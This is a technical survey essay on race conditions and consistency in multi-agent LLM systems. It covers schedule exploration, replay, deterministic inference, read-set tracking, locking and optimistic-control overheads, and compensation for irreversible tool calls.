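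The bound is a worst case, and the real probability is often higher because several schedules can trigger the same bug. For a crash in the file-compression program PBZIP2, Burckhardt and colleagues calculated a guaranteed probability of 0.0001 per run but measured 0.70 over a million runs. They measured zero for ordinary stress testing under heavy load. *Fray* (2025) offers the same method for Java programs and can replay an interleaving saved from an earlier run.

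### When the bug also needs a particular answer

The proof of this bound represents a program as a set of schedules, so a schedule fully determines what happens. With agents, the right schedule may not be enough. Suppose B pays immediately after reading 100 in only 10 percent of runs, and otherwise asks a person to confirm. The scheduler makes its random choices independently of the model, so the two probabilities multiply:

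0.1 × 1/90 = 1/900

Finding the overdraft with 95 percent probability now takes 2,695 runs instead of 269. If A must also take a branch that it chooses 10 percent of the time, independently of B, the bound falls to 1/9,000 and the number of runs rises to about 27,000.

The 10 percent must apply under the schedule that triggers the bug. An agent may act more cautiously under that schedule, for example because it has just seen a message from another agent. The value of k must cover the longest run, since a model may make extra tool calls in some runs.

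Each run also requires new model calls. Xia and colleagues reported an average of $0.19 and 93 seconds per run. At that rate, 269 runs would cost about $51 and take about seven hours if run one after another, and 2,695 runs would cost about $512 and take about 70 hours.

### Predicting other orders from one log

Predictive race detection avoids these reruns by searching for reorderings of a recorded run that contain a race, as *Dynamic Race Detection With O(1) Samples* (2025) describes. In the earlier example, a lock taken between two unprotected updates of `y` hid the race. A predictive detector can move thread 2's use of the lock to the start of the run. The two updates can then be next to each other, with nothing forcing their order.

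Such predictions assume what Șerbănuță, Chen and Roșu (2012), in *Maximal Causal Models for Sequentially Consistent Systems*, call *local determinism*, which means that a thread will take the same next step as in the log if its interactions with shared objects have been the same so far. Once a thread reads a value that differs from the log, prediction stops for that thread but can continue for others. The paper proves that this method finds every order of events that can be inferred from the log without seeing the program's code. For any other order, some program could have produced the log but could never run in that order.

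In a safe run of the account example, A reads 100 and pays 60, then B reads 40 and declines to pay. A detector can move B's read ahead of A's payment, so B reads 100. But the log doesn't show what B does after reading 100, so the prediction stops just before the payment that would overdraw the account. This limit also applies to ordinary threads.

Agents also break local determinism, because a model can produce different actions after identical reads. Still, if every agent has the same context at each step in the new order as it had in the log, the model could produce each recorded action again. The predicted run is therefore possible, even though a rerun might not reproduce it.

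The condition applies to everything in an agent's context, including content that wasn't read from shared objects. A tool may report the time, or the harness may add a notification. If reordering changes either one, the model receives an input that isn't in the log.

### Replaying recorded outputs

To reproduce the original run, a developer can record every model response and tool result. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) does this for multi-agent systems. It also records the dependencies between events and, because these may allow several valid orders, the order in which the events happened. During replay, the software supplies the recorded values, so the developer can inspect the failure repeatedly without calling the model.

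Recording matters most when another company hosts the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, doesn't guarantee that new calls to hosted models will exactly reproduce a run, because the models change over time. One of its modes reruns the original command using the recorded model responses and tool results.

Durable-execution engines such as Temporal recover from a crash by rerunning a workflow's code and supplying logged results until it reaches the point of failure. Temporal requires the code that coordinates activities to be deterministic. An activity such as a model call can return a different answer each time, because the engine reuses the logged answer. Khan cites these engines as production systems that enforce determinism and says they forbid nondeterministic activities, but Temporal allows them. A team of agents can therefore resume after a crash without repeating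 its completed model calls, but replay restores only the order that occurred.

Recorded outputs stop being valid when a changed order gives an agent a different context. Suppose a developer has a log of the overdraft and wants to know what would have happened if A had paid before B read the balance. B would then have read 40, but the log contains only the output B gave after reading 100. Replaying that output makes B pay 70 from a balance of 40, which the real agent might never do.

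In a controlled test by Khan, an agent read a shared value and assigned priorities to tickets. Changing only that value changed the agent's decision in 150 of 200 cases. The decision almost always changed when the old and new values were on opposite sides of a boundary between priorities, and usually stayed the same otherwise.

### Asking the model again at each branch

To explore a different order, the software can replay the log until the new order changes the model's context, then call the model from that point. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the run up to a chosen checkpoint from recorded responses and saved file versions, then makes one real model call there. *ControlScope* (2026) repeats the earlier tool calls in an isolated workspace and checks that the results match the log. Each branch then continues with new actions from the agent.

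Partial-order reduction still helps. Swapping two calls on different objects normally leaves both results the same, so the agents' contexts don't change and the recorded outputs remain valid. The software needs new model outputs only for orders that change what some agent sees. This depends on knowing everything each call reads and writes, and on the results not containing details such as the time.

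When the search needs new answers from the model, one sample may miss the harmful action. If the model chooses that action 5 percent of the time, the search needs 59 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Sampling 59 answers at one decision, then 59 more at the next decision for each of those answers, takes 59 + 59² = 3,540 model calls for a single order of steps. Running these calls one after another would take nearly five hours at the median of 4.9 seconds per call that Zhu and colleagues measured. A third decision raises the total to about 209,000 calls.

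When several samples lead to the same tool call, a search can save calls by continuing from only one of them. This is an approximation, because the text the model wrote before the call stays in its context and may affect later decisions. A search can also save calls by choosing in advance which events to replay. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trained a predictor to rank events by how much changing them would affect the run. On kinds of traces it hadn't seen before, its top five included 93 percent of the high-effect events. The method doesn't yet cover replays whose results vary randomly.

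### Making the model's output repeatable

One sample per context may not be enough, because a model can give different answers to the same input even when its *temperature* is set to zero. At that setting it always picks the most likely token, which in theory should make its answers identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested Qwen3-235B this way and found 80 different texts among 1,000 answers to one prompt. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

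The cause is rounding combined with changes in server load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions, so other people's requests can change an agent's answer. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations to use the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, which an improvement to one component reduced to 42.

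The serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes, which also work with random sampling if the server fixes the *seed*, the number that determines the random draws. But Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Vosti* that, with the model Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration they tested sometimes gave different scores for the next token when the server changed the batch, split the prompt differently or reused earlier work. Such differences don't always change the text. Qin and colleagues built a serving engine with a machine-checked proof of determinism, and its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

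Deterministic inference has also been slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one deterministic request to a batch forced the whole batch through slower calculations and cut throughput by 56 percent. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per token at 1.59 to 6.34 times normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times normal in vLLM's. The system it presents reduced this to 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, so speed may soon stop being the main objection for developers who run their own models.

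### A fixed answer can still change with a small change of input

Deterministic inference guarantees the same output for the same input, but it doesn't limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. The definition that Qin and colleagues use compares only requests with identical prompts and sampler states. When B reads 40 instead of 100, its prompt is different, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

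In that case the answer ought to change, but an irrelevant difference can also change it. Reordering two steps might alter a timestamp or the order of files in a listing, which might lead the agent to choose another action. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that even minor rounding differences in early tokens can lead a reasoning model to a different chain of thought, and a changed word in the prompt is a much larger disturbance than a rounding difference.

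Determinism therefore means the search takes less computation. With a fixed seed and tools that also behave deterministically, each schedule has only one outcome. A stateless checker can then run one order from each group instead of sampling 59 answers at every decision. But the result applies only to that seed, model version and starting prompt. If a user rewords the task, the agents may make different tool calls, and the checker has to start again.

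## Whether a checker can tell what an agent relied on

Version checks, log detectors, partial-order reduction and CoAgent's notifications all need a record of what each agent has read. A record of writes alone reveals only conflicts in which two agents change the same item, and the agents in the canary example never did. To detect that failure, a checker needs to know that B read `geo` and that A read the list of deployments. If either read is missing from the record, the precedence graph has no cycle, and the checker passes the run as serializable.

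A record can also contain too much. If an agent opened a file but didn't use it, a change to that file is harmless, but the checker still reports a conflict. The ideal record would list exactly what the agent relied on.

### Why an agent's reads are hard to list

Lyu and colleagues point out that agents read widely, searching entire repositories and listing every object in a part of a cluster. Suppose each item an agent reads has a 1 percent chance of changing before the agent finishes, independently of the others. The agent then has about a 10 percent chance of at least one conflict if it has read 10 items, and a 95 percent chance if it has read 300, even if its work depends on only a few of them.

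An agent can also rely on a search finding nothing. For example, it may rename a function because a search found no other file that calls it. If another agent then adds a file that calls the function, the first agent's premise becomes false, although nothing it read has changed. Database researchers call the new item a *phantom*. The canary was a phantom for agent A, which had listed the deployments before the canary existed.

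Shell commands hide all their reads. For example, a test suite may open hundreds of files and print one line. Lyu and colleagues explain that a general program doesn't divide into a read set and a write set the way a database query does, and that the shell tracks neither.

An agent can rely on information without requesting it at that moment. It may open a file at step 5 and use it at step 12 because the text is still in its context or in notes it saved. It may also rely on a file it never opened. If agent A reads the database schema and tells agent B that the project uses PostgreSQL, B's later work depends on the schema, but B's own requests include at most A's message.

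### Rebuilding the reads from requests

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) presents a server that reconstructs each agent's read set from its web requests. The server stores the agents' shared text in *shards*, each with a name and a version number. Khan defines a *structural race* as a history in which two agents read the same version of a shard, each generate a change, and both commit against that version without rereading the shard after the first commit.

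This definition depends only on recorded events, not on what the text means. Earlier drafts of the paper defined a race by whether the final state lay outside every valid path to the goal. Reviewers called that circular because there was no agreed way to decide which paths are valid for ordinary text.

The paper also applies the term to stale reads across shards, which the formal definition doesn't cover. In Khan's example, two agents read a shared schema that specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent switches the schema to SQLite, and the first two then commit a migration script and tests written for PostgreSQL. No agent overwrites another's work, but two of the shards now contain work for the wrong database.

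To catch such cases, the server adds the shard's name and version to the agent's log each time the agent requests a shard. When the agent commits a change, the server takes a lock that keeps out other commits and then works through these steps:

1. It compares the logged version of every other shard the agent has read with the current version, and rejects the commit if any has changed.
2. It compares the version of the target shard with the version the agent expected, and rejects the commit if they differ.
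3. Otherwise, it stores the new text and raises the shard's version by one.

In the example, the server rejects both commits because the schema has changed from version 3 to version 4. The agents then reread the schema and rewrite their work. The web's standard version check, the ETag, would have missed the change because it covers only the item an agent is writing. S-Bus makes the same kind of check as STORM, but for any text on the server, and it needs no extra code in the agents.

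Khan calls the resulting guarantee *Observable-Read Isolation*. If a commit succeeds, nobody has changed any of the other shards in the agent's log between the logged read and the commit. A machine-checked proof establishes this for any number of agents, assuming one basic axiom, but only for an abstract model and not for the server's code. The guarantee also assumes that requests arrive in order, which newer versions of HTTP don't ensure, and that agents don't forge their requests. It doesn't cover phantoms or anything an agent reads from another system.

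### What 884,110 clean commits show

Khan counted a corruption whenever a server accepted a commit even though the agent's log contained an outdated version. There were none in 884,110 commit attempts across S-Bus and two equivalent servers, one built on PostgreSQL and the other on Redis, a fast in-memory store. The servers refused 427,308 of these attempts because of a conflict. In another part of the test, each agent wrote only to its own shard, and no conflicts arose in 200,880 attempts.

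The result is strong evidence that the servers carry out the check correctly. It can't rule out that an agent acted on outdated information, because the test looks for outdated versions in the same log that the server uses to prevent them. If an agent relied on something missing from the log, neither the server nor the test would detect it.

### How many reads stay hidden

To estimate how much the log misses, Khan recorded 8,400 steps by agents running GPT-4o mini on tasks derived from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Khan counted a hidden read whenever an agent's output named a shard it hadn't requested. Of 128,622 reads, 73.9 percent were hidden, ranging from 51 to 84 percent across ten kinds of task. The true share could be higher, because an agent can use a shard's content without naming the shard.

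Lyu and colleagues cite this result as 74 percent of reads being invisible to S-Bus, a figure that is correct only for single steps. If an agent requests a shard at step 5 and mentions it at step 12, the mention counts as hidden, even though the log still holds the version from step 5 and the server checks that version at commit. In a follow-up test, agents reported which shards they had used, and the log contained 99.8 percent of them. The agents had requested 44.3 percent in the same step and 55.5 percent earlier in the session.

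The 99.8 percent depends on the agents' own reports, which are unreliable. Khan had two language models and one person judge 400 pairs of a step and a shard. The models rejected 32 percent of the agents' reported uses as not genuine, and the person rejected 49 percent. The person and the main model judge both gave a clear yes or no on only 93 of the 400 pairs, though they agreed on nearly all of those.

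The two error rates don't support Khan's conclusion that the log covers less than 70 percent of the reads that really influenced the agents. The log contains 998 of every 1,000 reported uses. If 320 of the 1,000 weren't genuine, the log still contains at least 678 of the 680 that were. Exaggerated reports may instead cause false alarms, in which the server rejects a commit over a shard the agent never used. Coverage would be lower if agents relied on shards they didn't report. Khan acknowledges that this may happen, but the error rates don't measure it.

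In a test with 2,100 steps, a keyword search of the agents' text found only 7 percent of the shards that agents said they had used. A separate language model that read each change and listed the shards behind it found 59 to 77 percent, but 8 to 21 percent of the shards it listed weren't in the agents' reports.

A complete log can still mislead, because it records which version an agent last requested, not which version its text reflects. Khan built a wrapper that detected mentions of a shard and requested the shard again, but the wrapper didn't make the model rewrite its answer. The log was up to date, but the answer was still based on the old value. In all 20 trials, the final state was as corrupt as without any check.

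### Conflicts that change nothing

An undetected stale read isn't always harmful. In another of Khan's experiments, four agents wrote to one shard, and in half the runs one of them worked from an old copy in its prompt. S-Bus couldn't detect this, because the agent committed against the current version and had never requested the old text again. A language model judged 29 percent of these runs to be corrupted, compared with 41 percent of the runs in which all the agents had current text. Khan suggests that agents with identical information proposed redundant changes, while the agent with the old copy added variety.

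Detected conflicts may also be harmless. Khan had four agents design a data pipeline, each writing one part and reading all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 commits (92 percent) went through although the agent's log contained an outdated version. With the check, none of 638 did. Khan didn't measure whether the 590 commits made the designs worse.

A separate experiment compared the quality of results from 300 runs with the check and 300 without. In each run, four agents with one shard each worked on software tasks. A language model gave all 600 results the top rating, coherent, so the experiment couldn't have shown a benefit from the check. Khan also hadn't compared the model's ratings with human ones.

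In the June paper that defines stale generation, Khan tests more directly whether a reading mattered, by rerunning agents with the current value in place of one flagged as stale. In a controlled version, the values were invented and agents chose among three priority levels, so a program could compare their answers exactly.

| Agent's task | Cases | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a priority to a ticket (controlled) | 200 | 150 (75%) |
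| Reviewer assesses a document | 43 | 43 (100%) |
| Engineer resolves a ticket | 33 | 18 (55%) |
| Editor writes a definition | 100 | 0 |

The reviewer had to judge the value itself, while the editor did not use it. The engineer needed the ticket's priority but could often work it out by reading the ticket.

In every case in the last three rows, the stale value was an empty entry that another agent later filled. The reviewer was comparing a blank document with a written one, so the review unsurprisingly always changed. A document with one outdated sentence might have changed far fewer reviews. Only the controlled test replaced one real value with another.

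Khan also needed a judge to decide whether two free-text answers amounted to the same decision, and used a language model. A person who checked 60 cases without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it on 59. Random variation in sampling might also have changed some decisions. It never did so in 100 pairs of the editor's answers, but the other roles may be less stable.

### Tracking the lines an agent read

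A more precise record can reduce false alarms. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) presents Concord, which links each piece of text in an agent's context to the file and lines it came from. Concord responds only to edits that overlap those lines. It replaces the old text in the agent's context if the edit is small; for larger edits, it removes the old text and tells the agent to read the file again.

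They tested this on 40 questions whose answers were in local files. Each file contained a false fact when the agent opened it, and the test software restored the true fact immediately afterwards. All three models answered every question correctly when the files were true from the start, so any errors came from the outdated text. The table shows correct answers out of 40.

| Model | Old text left in place | Alert naming the changed file | Agent must view the changes | Concord |
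|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

Detecting that an agent's reading is out of date is therefore not enough. When the software only named the changed file, the models still answered between 9 and 17 of the questions incorrectly. CoAgent's notifications include the new value, so they are more like the setup where agents had to view the changes.

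The test favoured Concord because the file changed before the agent had drawn any conclusions from it. If the agent had already written that free shipping starts at $100, correcting the original text would have left that sentence in the agent's context. The tested version detected only edits made with one particular tool, so it would miss a change made from the shell.

Tracking lines can also miss conflicts. Suppose an agent reads the first 50 lines of a settings file, which set the free-shipping threshold at $100. Another agent then adds a line near the end that overrides the threshold. The edit doesn't overlap the lines the first agent read, so Concord does nothing. Checking the whole file's version would have caught the conflict.

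### Which error each remedy risks

CoAgent depends on declared footprints, which avoid the need to guess from text. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also uses them, to decide which calls a program may safely reorder. It checks its conflict rule by replaying calls, not by proof. A checker misses conflicts if a declaration omits something, and raises more false alarms if a declaration is too broad.

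*CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) derives declarations from behaviour by comparing the state before and after each call. It draws on 5,188 recorded traces and 2,041 successful test calls, and classifies a function as a read if no successful call changed anything. A function that writes only in rare circumstances could therefore pass as a read. The method can help complete the write half of a footprint, but it can't show which items a function reads, because reading leaves the state unchanged, so somebody still has to declare those.

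Wider locks guard against incomplete declarations. If a search locks the whole directory, no other agent can change a file that the search opened, or add a file that would have altered its result. Wider locks also cause more false conflicts, because two agents working on unrelated files in that directory block each other. A version check that covers too much causes false conflicts too, as it did for B in the canary run under optimistic control. A wider lock also does not protect an agent that learned a fact from a message and never locked the source of that fact.

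Khan proposes a third remedy, filtering alerts by the agent's role. The detector still reports every stale reading, but the system acts on a report only if agents in that role change their decisions often enough. The 176 alerts from the reviewer, engineer and editor show the trade-off. Here, a false alarm is an alert that would not have changed the agent's decision.

| Roles whose alerts the system acts on | False alarms | Missed conflicts |
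|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, engineer and editor | 115 | 0 |
| Reviewer and engineer | 15 | 0 |
| Reviewer only | 0 | 18 |

Ignoring the editor's alerts removes 100 false alarms and misses no real conflicts in this sample. The engineer's alerts include 18 real conflicts and 15 false alarms, so an agent's role alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

These results are also optimistic because they apply the filter to the same cases that supplied the rates. Even for the same editor, 0 changes in 100 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6 percent. An editor with a different task, such as updating a notice to match the current trip date, could depend entirely on what it read, and a filter based on the old rate would then discard the alerts that mattered. Khan keeps the filter separate from the verified detector, so someone can still check the discarded alerts later.

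## What prevention costs in time and tokens

The harm from false alarms depends on the remedy. A team can tolerate many if an agent only has to reread a file, but a few may cancel the benefit of working in parallel if an agent has to restart its task. Measurements of the overhead of prevention appear to conflict. Lyu and colleagues found that locking and optimistic control lost nearly all the speed gained by running agents in parallel. Khan found that snapshot isolation cost little or nothing extra, and that locking cost at most 2.3 times as much as no protection, well below the tenfold penalty researchers commonly assume.

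### Ten pairs of tasks that conflict

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. Tasks in these benchmarks never compete for the same data, so the team handwrote a second task to pair with each one, chosen so that the pair would produce a textbook anomaly. They ran each pair ten times under each of five methods. One method was CoAgent, and its 100 trials are the ones with five misjudged notifications. A trial passed if its final state matched the result of running the two agents serially, in either order, and failed if the system aborted the same agent five times in a row. The table gives speed and token use relative to running the agents serially.

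| Method | Speed | Tokens | Deadlocks or aborts per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 1 | 1 | None |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | None |

Uncoordinated agents were the fastest, but only 13 percent of their trials passed. Their speedup was 1.5 rather than 2 because a pair of tasks takes as long as the slower one.

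Most deadlocks, like the one in the canary run, came from shared locks that agents took while surveying the system. The aborted agent then restarted with an empty context. Under optimistic control, the worst pair used 2.33 times as many tokens as serial execution. Lyu and colleagues describe this method in two ways. In their set-up, the system aborts an agent at the first conflict, but in the canary run both agents finished their work before the check, which wastes more tokens.

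### Three measurements with small overheads

Khan compares protected agents with the same agents running without protection, not with agents that take turns. The comparison uses three small workloads. In the first, an editor and a reviewer share a document. In the second, a planner hands a plan to an executor. In the third, called triage, a reporter, a triager and an engineer handle a ticket. Khan ran each workload 100 times under each of three methods, first with GPT-4o and then with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

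With snapshot isolation, the average cost on GPT-4o stayed within about 3 percent of the cost without protection, and the Claude runs showed no detectable difference either. Khan presents this as a result about serializable snapshot isolation, but the runs used ordinary snapshot isolation.

Locking was expensive only in triage, where it raised the cost of a session by 62 percent on GPT-4o (from 0.32 to 0.52 cents) and by 124 percent on Claude (from 1.24 to 2.77 cents). It also raised the median session time on Claude from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. For the editor and reviewer on GPT-4o, locking probably added around 5 percent, since the two confidence intervals don't overlap, although Khan calls this overhead statistically zero.

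The figure of 8 percent for snapshot isolation comes from another study, with 270 sessions on GPT-4o. Khan's software aborted operations at random, with a probability of 5 percent per commit under serializable snapshot isolation and 20 percent per write under locking. Comparing sessions with the same random seed, Khan found that snapshot isolation added 91 tokens, or about 8 percent, to the planner and executor's work, with a plausible range of 32 to 150 tokens. This overhead depends on the abort rate Khan chose, so it doesn't show how often real conflicts would cause aborts.

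In this study, locking increased token use in triage by only 5.6 percent, whereas in the earlier study it raised the bill by 62 percent. Khan suggests that a bill overstates the real delay, because models process repeated text quickly. But the token count itself barely rose, so the increase was more likely smaller because random aborts replaced real contention for locks.

Khan's third measurement used real conflicts, in 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini. Between 2 and 16 agents competed for one item, or eight agents for 2 to 32 items. The extra tokens under serializable snapshot isolation followed a straight line:

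extra tokens ≈ 108% × abort rate

The abort rate here is the number of aborts per operation. At a rate of 0.09, the lowest Khan measured, agents used 9.9 percent more tokens. At 0.93, the highest, they used about twice as many, so each abort wasted about one generation. Locking used almost no extra tokens, but Khan estimates from individual call times that it made 16 agents take several times as long.

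### How much contention explains

The Khan and Lyu results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khan compares coordinated agents with uncoordinated ones. By that measure, optimistic control in the Lyu experiment took about 1.6 times as long (1.5/0.93) and locking about 1.4 times as long. In Khan's worst case, locking took twice as long. Khan can fairly call this slowdown bounded, but two agents can at most halve the time one agent takes, so a method that doubles their time leaves no reason to run them in parallel.

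Khan's line also predicts much of the increase in token use that Lyu and colleagues measured. With two agents per trial, 0.95 aborts per trial is 0.475 per task, for which the line predicts 51 percent more tokens, compared with the measured 83 percent. The difference may be because the aborted agents had longer tasks or used more tokens on their second attempt.

The time depends strongly on contention. In a rough calculation, a pair of tasks that takes 1 unit of time serially takes 1/1.5 = 0.67 units concurrently if there are no conflicts. Each restart repeats one of the two tasks, which adds about 0.5 units.

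| Restarts per trial | Time | Speed relative to serial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.39 |

The speed in the first row is close to the measured 0.93. In the last row, optimistic control is about as fast as CoAgent was on the conflicting pairs, although CoAgent would probably also gain from fewer conflicts. Because nearly every pair in the Lyu experiment conflicted, its results don't show that optimistic control is a poor choice for a team whose agents rarely conflict.

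### Broad reads and broad declarations

How many items an agent reads affects how often it must restart. Khan's agents read one or two shared items, while B in the canary run surveyed a whole cluster. By Khan's line, and assuming each conflict causes one abort, the agent in the earlier example that read 10 items would use about 10 percent more tokens, and the one that read 300 would use about 103 percent more. These estimates extrapolate from Khan's data, which doesn't cover read sets this large.

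Broad declarations have a similar effect when the system separates agents in advance. In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) had a planning model declare which parts of the code each task would change, and made two agents take turns if their declarations overlapped. The test ran each of 30 pairs of coding tasks from Khatua and colleagues' CooperBench three times under each arrangement. Half the pairs were labelled as conflicting. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code. The times are estimates because the model calls ran one at a time.

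| Arrangement | Pairs passed | Runs where agents took turns | Estimated time | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 23.3% | 0% | 134.2 s | $0.028 |
| Broad declarations | 50.0% | 96.7% | 188.0 s | $0.092 |
| Narrow declarations | 22.2% | 40.0% | 172.3 s | $0.085 |
| Always in turn | 50.0% | 100% | 181.4 s | $0.025 |

Broad declarations were as reliable as taking turns because they nearly always made the agents work in sequence. They were slightly slower than taking turns and cost almost four times as much, mostly because of the planning model. In 42 of the 45 runs on pairs without a labelled conflict, the agents still worked in sequence, and this didn't raise the pass rate.

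With narrow declarations, agents did more of their work in parallel, but the system stopped 46 of 90 runs when an agent tried to edit code outside its declaration. In 45 of those runs, the planner had named the right file but not the right part of it. The lower time in the table is not a gain, because many runs ended early.

### Longer tasks and longer waits

Task length matters most for locks, because an agent may hold one for as long as it works. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Atomix* while testing their own runtime, which delays final effects until earlier conflicting work has finished. Four agents tried to cancel or change the same shop order, with a short scripted pause in place of a model's reasoning. A lock held for the whole task prevented conflicting changes but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. Optimistic control avoided waiting but rejected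 commits.

Mohammadi and colleagues report 3,000 of those rejections per 100 runs in the text, but three per run in a table note about runs with GPT-4o mini. The lower figure makes more sense for four agents competing for one order, since the first commit succeeds and the other three fail. The note also gives seven rejections for eight agents, which fits this pattern.

A single lock for all orders caused delays even when every agent worked on a different one.

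| Agents | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 4 | 45 ms |
| 8 | 105 ms |
| 16 | 564 ms |
| 32 | 1,163 ms |
| 64 | 2,369 ms |

These figures fit a simple queue. If n agents arrive together and each holds the lock for a time h, the average wait is h × (n − 1)/2. The first two rows match a holding time of 30 milliseconds, and the others match 75 milliseconds. The median request in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected took 38 seconds. If each agent held the lock that long, the average wait would be 57 seconds with four agents and about 20 minutes with 64. Using a separate lock for each order would avoid these waits, unless agents read so widely that their locks overlap.

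In a further test, GPT-4o mini took about 0.7 seconds to respond between the read and the write. Waiting time per run was 1,651 milliseconds with the whole-task lock and 635 milliseconds with Atomix, which had shown almost no waiting in the scripted version. Mohammadi and colleagues measured waits and rejections but not tokens. Atomix also aborts and retries a transaction if the data it read is out of date, so agents may have repeated work even though Atomix had zero rejected commits.

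Under optimistic control, task length has less effect on the relative overhead of an abort. Restarting a ten-minute task wastes more tokens than restarting a ten-second one, but in both cases the agent does its task twice. Longer tasks are more likely to be aborted, because other agents have more time to change something the agent has read.

### What an abort throws away

The experiments also use the word "abort" for different losses.

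| Experiment | What the agent loses |
|---|---|
| Khan, editor and reviewer | The reviewer's change, which nobody redoes |
| Khan, agents competing for items | One generation, which the model repeats |
| Lyu and colleagues, classical methods | The whole task so far |
| Liu and colleagues, STORM | One write, while the agent keeps its context |

This difference explains part of Khan's low figures. In the editor and reviewer workload, both locking and snapshot isolation dropped the reviewer's change in every session. Each session still cost about as much as an unprotected one because the model had already generated the review. A price comparison that doesn't check whether the team finished its work would make both methods appear to provide protection at little extra cost.

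STORM avoids both losses because a rejected agent receives the changes and tries again. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Commit0-Lite and divided each arrangement's total cost and time by the percentage of all tests it passed.

| Arrangement | Cost per point | Minutes per point |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $3.20 | 18.8 |
| Shared workspace, instructions only | $7.70 | 29.1 |
| Separate copies | $8.60 | 20.9 |
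| STORM | $6.30 | 16.8 |

With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM was also cheaper per point than separate copies, but a single agent was cheapest with all three models. These figures combine the cost of rejected writes with the benefit of better code, which came partly from the comments agents left for one another, so we can't work out from them what one rejection costs. Raising the limit from two coding agents to eight increased the total bill from $199 to $429 and the share of tests passed from 38.2 to 69.7 percent, while the time stayed at about 13 hours. This suggests that rejections didn't increase fast enough to cancel the gain from adding agents.

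### Tests by each system's own developers

Each team tested its own system against rival methods it had built itself, so the rivals may have been weak. In Lyu and colleagues' version of optimistic control, a restarted agent had to survey the cluster again from the beginning. A stronger version could keep the agent's context and tell it which reading had changed, as STORM does. None of these experiments ran CoAgent and STORM on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much CoAgent's ranks and inverses help beyond such a message. Weak rivals are less of a concern in Nikolaev's results, because the more selective version of Claim Plane did worse than simply taking turns.

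The models are also older than those in use in December 2026, and Khan's main overhead figures come from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A newer model may generate faster, leaving less time for another agent to interfere, but it may also take on longer tasks and read more files. Each abort adds about one generation because the work is repeated, and this depends less on the model. A team that records its own abort rate can therefore roughly estimate its token overhead. At five aborts per 100 operations, the line gives about 5 percent, if each abort repeats one operation and not the whole task.

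## Actions that cannot be undone and attackers who choose the moment

Aborting an agent's transaction wastes only tokens as long as the agent has changed nothing outside the system. When a database aborts a transaction, it discards writes that no other transaction has seen. But if an agent has already emailed a customer, aborting its transaction doesn't unsend the email, and restarting the agent may send it again.

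### Repeatable, reversible and irreversible calls

A tool call is *repeatable*, or idempotent, if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. It is *reversible* if a later call can restore the earlier state, and *irreversible* if none can. A call can be repeatable without being reversible, and vice versa.

| Tool call | Effect of making it twice | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Set a label to "blue" | Same as once | Restore the old label |
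| Create a calendar entry | Two entries | Delete the entry |
| Reserve a hotel room | Two rooms | Cancel, perhaps for a fee |
| Delete a file that has no copy | Same as once | Impossible |
| Send an email | Two emails | Impossible |

*Small agents should know what their tools do* uses such categories in three rules that a program can check in a log. An agent must get the user's confirmation before a destructive call, must not repeat a non-repeatable write, and must read state before changing it. As stated, the last rule does not limit how old that reading can be. In the account example, B's payment of 70 would pass because B had read the balance, even though A paid 60 between B's reading and B's payment.

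### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses database transactions that run so long they hold up shorter ones. A *saga* splits a long transaction into a sequence of short steps, each committing as soon as it finishes. Each step has a compensation, a later action that reverses its effect. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensations amend the partial result.

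Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and emails the customer a confirmation. Suppose it reserves the hotel and the car, sends the email and then fails to get a flight. The software can cancel the car and then the hotel, though the hotel may charge a fee, but it can't recall the email. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a guide to connecting business software, describes the usual remedy when a letter is already in the post, which is to phone the customer and ask them to ignore it.

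A better order of steps would have avoided this. Microsoft uses the term *pivot* for the step in a saga after which the software no longer compensates earlier steps. A developer can put reversible steps before the pivot and send the email only once the flight is certain.

Compensation is also weaker than a database rollback. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that it doesn't necessarily restore the original state, and advises making each compensating step repeatable in case the compensation fails. Compensation can also run too early. In one failure that arc42's *saga pattern* lists, a charge times out, the software refunds it, and the charge then goes through.

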